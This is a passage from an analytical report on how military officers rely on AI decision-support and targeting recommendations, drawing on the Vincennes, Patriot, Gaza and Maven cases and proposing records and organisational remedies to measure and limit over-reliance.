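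The experiment would take a lot of officers' time because wrong recommendations have to be fairly rare if officers are to treat the system as useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one at West Point (8.3% against 18.2%), researchers would need about 180 wrong recommendations in each group, even if every decision were independent. If one plan in ten were wrong, each group would have to judge 1,800 plans. At an hour per plan, that would take 1,800 hours of officers' time per group, whereas classifying 1,800 aircraft at ten seconds each takes five hours.

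Researchers could save time by making half the plans flawed, but officers would soon notice and start checking everything. They could also give each officer several sound plans before a single flawed one and compare only the decisions on that last plan. With 180 officers in each group and five plans per officer, the experiment would still take 1,800 hours in total, but each officer would spend only five.

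## Reliance on recommendations in real operations

Unlike in experiments, people can die in real operations when an officer follows bad advice. But nobody varies the advice at random in real operations, and detailed records tend to become public only after a disaster. Four episodes have left enough evidence to examine. All four concern identifying aircraft or selecting targets, and none includes a documented case of a commander accepting or refusing a machine's complete course of action.

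### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, and flew towards the ship. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Investigators could compare what the crew remembered with tapes of the ship's own data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows how far the two differed:

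| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending |
| Route | Inside a civil airway 20 miles wide, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |
| Transponder code | One that civilian and military aircraft both use | One that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
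| Type of aircraft | No automatic identification | F-14 |

The F-14 code was probably a real signal from another aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers a radar signal with a code. A sailor had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to pick up replies from the area around the airfield. The code he attributed to the airliner could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

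The mistake about height is harder to explain. The operators' consoles displayed the height as a number, which kept rising, but the sailor who coordinated tactical information called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking his own console, and later said that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain was busy with the gunboats and followed the battle on a large screen that could not display height. The investigators thought that stress might have led the sailor to fit the data to the attack he expected. They also considered that he might simply have mixed up the figures for height and distance.

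*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that the Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The later claim that the crew rejected correct advice is based on this account, but the official record supports only the part about the climb. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian may come from the transponder code, which a fighter could also have sent.

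The crew missed a correct number, attributed a signal to the wrong source, and believed what they told one another. The system had not made a recommendation, so they had none to refuse. Calling this algorithm aversion also leaves out how much the captain relied on people.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had decided the outcome, since the aircraft was not answering warnings and the captain had almost no time left. The commanding officer of the nearby frigate *Sides* judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but it was not flying towards his ship.

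### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement. They describe this as automation bias. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, also writes that the crews trusted the classification over human observations that contradicted it. The Register (2004) reported British findings on the Tornado that the troops were inexperienced and relied heavily on technology, but also that they lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft, and that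 its friend-or-foe system had failed. These findings are less clear evidence of automation bias, because a crew with little other information may follow a wrong classification without being biased.

The US Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements were friendly fire. The battery crews also shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, according to MIT Technology Review, so the 18% probably means two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. This figure does not measure how far crews relied on the system, because it leaves out cases in which the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire.

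The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, spent almost a year studying Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reported from the public summary that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators had too small a role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

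Army guidance from 2002, not the crews, made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. The default made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave only seconds to react, but much less sense when many allied aircraft were in the air.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The evidence from Gaza since 2023 comes mainly from journalists' anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that intelligence officers he interviewed said a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another system, Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

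The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree about what the software does, but less about how targets were reviewed, since the rules may have required an independent examination that some officers did not carry out. Only the system's logs could show how common 20-second reviews were, and no inquiry has published them. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and says his argument does not depend on it.

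Shereshevsky's experiment with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, but its participants did not have a long queue of targets to clear. An officer with 20 seconds per target can do little to check a recommendation, even if sceptical of it.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. In his illustration, analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law of war does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and they have often left some alone because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. If software removes that limit, destruction could increase even if every recommendation is correct. He leaves open whether the destruction in Gaza would have been much smaller without the software.

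### Maven and the strikes on Iran, 2026

Shereshevsky notes reports that decision-support systems played a central part in the American and Israeli operations against Iran. There is little public evidence about Maven, the US military's system for combining information. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that advanced AI tools could reduce processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

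*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper and gives the best-known figure for Maven's efficiency. Using Maven, a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The corps did this several years before the strikes on Iran, so the figure does not show how Maven performed in those strikes.

Neither the statement nor the figure shows how many recommendations commanders received, how long anyone examined them or how many they refused. Cooper's "seconds" might refer only to the time spent searching images, and officers could still have taken an hour to decide. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each is responsible for 100 times as many. The other 1,980 people may have spent most of their time sorting and copying, but some of them might also have noticed mistakes.

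Kahn describes a hopeful outcome in which people leave technical details to the machine and spend more time on questions such as whether a strike is legal. That depends on whether the headquarters uses the time it saves to think about such questions or to conduct more strikes.

### Reliance without individual bias

An officer who distrusts a system may still approve nearly everything it recommends, because of how the organisation has arranged the work.

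A procedure can count inaction as acceptance. In Patriot's automatic engagement mode, the battery fires unless somebody stops it, so an operator who is still undecided has in effect accepted the engagement. A headquarters can create a milder version by requiring a written reason for refusing a recommendation but none for following it. Talbert describes software that takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it.

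Staffing and workload determine how long officers can spend reviewing each recommendation. Suppose three officers have eight hours to check 50 recommendations. They can spend almost 29 minutes on each. If the software produces 500 recommendations and the staff stays the same, they have less than three minutes for each. If a typical flaw takes ten minutes to find, they will miss nearly all such flaws. An outside observer will see officers following wrong advice, but replacing them with more sceptical officers would not help, because the new officers would have no more time.

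Quotas can have this effect even when there is plenty of time. If officers must approve 40 of 50 recommendations and only 35 are sound, they will approve at least five unsound ones, however good their judgement is. A staff that must give its commander a finished course of action every morning may likewise submit the machine's plan because it has nothing else ready.

None of these arrangements would appear in a laboratory test of individual officers. The West Point cadets and the Israeli personnel might have behaved quite differently if they had had a quota to meet.

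### Options that never reach the commander

Software can also produce reliance by filtering what the commander sees. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". The system discards the other plausible targets first, so the commander can only approve or reject the one that is left. This differs from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system favours it.

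This is not as distinct from automation bias as he insists, because automation bias also includes errors of omission. The students in the flight simulator made such errors, but they could have checked the gauges. A commander in the triage trap may have nothing comparable to check, so training commanders to be more careful will not help much.

Suppose the software filters possible plans and displays the best one 80% of the time, and a commander who sees the best plan chooses it 90% of the time. The commander will then choose the best plan in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9). Always choosing the best plan when it is shown would raise this only to 80%. Improving the filter so that it displays the best plan 95% of the time would raise it to about 86% with the same commander.

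The record of a commander's choices may also make the commander look more independent of the program than they are. If a program generates 40 plans for crossing a river and displays three, all of which use a floating bridge, a commander who picks one has rejected two of the three. The record of that choice would not show that the program had already dropped every plan that used boats.

An enemy can learn to exploit the filter by looking unimportant. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's feed a lower priority. An analyst later found him by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. One exercise cannot show how often this happens.

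Talbert proposes that one person should find a target and another authorise the strike, and that the second person should first explain in a sentence why the target qualifies. He also wants systems to hide their confidence until the user has made a judgement. These measures help with options that the system shows to a person. For options it leaves out, he wants doctrine to specify when a system must display rival explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He accepts that some of this would be impractical in missile defence, where the crew has only seconds.

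### Human staffs filter too

Every commander depends on someone else to narrow down the options. Staffs have always discarded most of their ideas before a briefing, sometimes because a senior officer disliked them. In the Air Force's second trial, some tools produced more solutions than anyone could read.

The *Vincennes* strongly supports this side of the argument. Her captain relied on his crew's reports about the aircraft, which were less accurate than the machine's data. Crowe considered such dependence unavoidable because nobody can double-check every report during a battle. A commander who removed the software to avoid its filtering would still depend on people to filter information, and they might be slower and no more accurate.

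It is therefore useful to compare human staffs and programs as filters, by how often each drops a good option and how easily the commander can get it back. A human staff has some advantages. The commander can ask an officer what else the staff considered, and officers in different headquarters will have different blind spots. If every headquarters uses the same program, all of them may discard the same good option, and an enemy who has fooled one has a way to fool the rest. However, a program can keep a complete list of what it removed and why, which few staffs do. A commander could have someone examine a sample of that list every week.

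### What organisations could change

The evidence for organisational remedies comes mostly from accidents and from experiments on other tasks. It is better for some remedies than for others.

CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a decision-support system, and be ready to change its settings as conditions change. The Patriot losses support this, since a default meant for missiles proved dangerous among friendly aircraft. But the advice works only if someone notices the change. A rule that permits the software for "ordinary river crossings" will not help a staff that has not thought of drones. American policy does not address this problem. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that gives commanders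 ranked courses of action.

CSET also recommends thorough training for operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular recertification for units. The evidence that training works is mixed. In Skitka's study, it helped students when the system gave wrong instructions but not when it missed events. The Navy had trained Aegis crews to treat the system's output with caution, but this did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster. The investigators recommended exercises with simulated airliners among the hostile aircraft. These would let crews practice the decision that the *Vincennes* crew got wrong, and would probably help more than an examination on how the software works.

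A second officer who reads only the first officer's summary adds little as a reviewer. The adviser aboard the *Vincennes* was an experienced officer in a position to catch the error, but he repeated it because he did not look at the number himself. Crist thought putting an inexperienced officer in another air-defence post had removed a further check. In Skitka's test, pairs did no better than people working alone. The reviewer should therefore start from the original data and, for a course of action, from the options the software removed. This takes people and time, and a headquarters that bought the software to save both may be reluctant to do it.

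The case for keeping records is the strongest. After the shooting, the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The crew sincerely believed their report, and without the tapes investigators might have accepted it.

CSET proposes that an officer in each unit should document flaws and mistakes, much as the armed services already report accidents. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, goes further, calling for an independent board to investigate every AI-related failure. Both would help an army learn from its errors, but incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they leave out good plans that commanders rejected and bad plans that happened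 to work.

Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, argues that a good record of past results is not enough to justify trust in recommended plans, because a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a chance pattern in the data. He proposes judging how well the people, software and data as a whole fit their surroundings, based on whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, help people form plausible explanations, and improve through feedback.

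In Pfaff's opening example, a program detects enemy vehicles that have spread out too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or cover for something valuable such as air-defence weapons. They adjust the program to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, while it searches earlier reports for a precedent. The soldiers use the software to test explanations instead of accepting one, which is a good model for a staff. The example is imaginary, however, and an army would still have to show that units with higher scores for "fit" choose better plans.

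### Records that would show how often people accept advice

Measuring acceptance would require a log of every recommendation, including the ones that caused no trouble. For a course of action, the log would need at least these entries:

- the plans the software generated, the ones it displayed, and its reason for dropping the rest
- any view the commander had recorded before seeing them
- when the plan appeared, when the commander decided, and which supporting evidence anyone opened in between
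- whether the commander accepted, changed or refused the plan, with a short reason for acceptances as well as refusals
- what the staff knew at the time, and what happened afterwards.

The log's entry for changes matters because commanders often alter a plan instead of accepting or refusing it outright. If a commander keeps the machine's route but doubles the escort, the log should record both decisions.

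The log would give only the overall acceptance rate. To measure how often officers accept wrong recommendations, reviewers would have to judge a random sample using only what the staff knew at the time, without knowing what the commander decided or how the operation ended. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target recommendations a month, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers examine 50 of them at random each month. They would find two or three wrong ones a month, or about 30 a year. If officers had accepted 15 of those 30, the estimated acceptance rate for wrong recommendations would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 68%.

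That would be a rough figure, but no army has published a better one. A headquarters that plans a few dozen operations a year would need far longer to collect 30 wrong courses of action, so armies would have to pool records from many units and include exercises. They would also have to protect officers who record their reasons honestly, because those who expect punishment for overriding the software, or for following it into a failure, will soon learn to write uninformative reasons.
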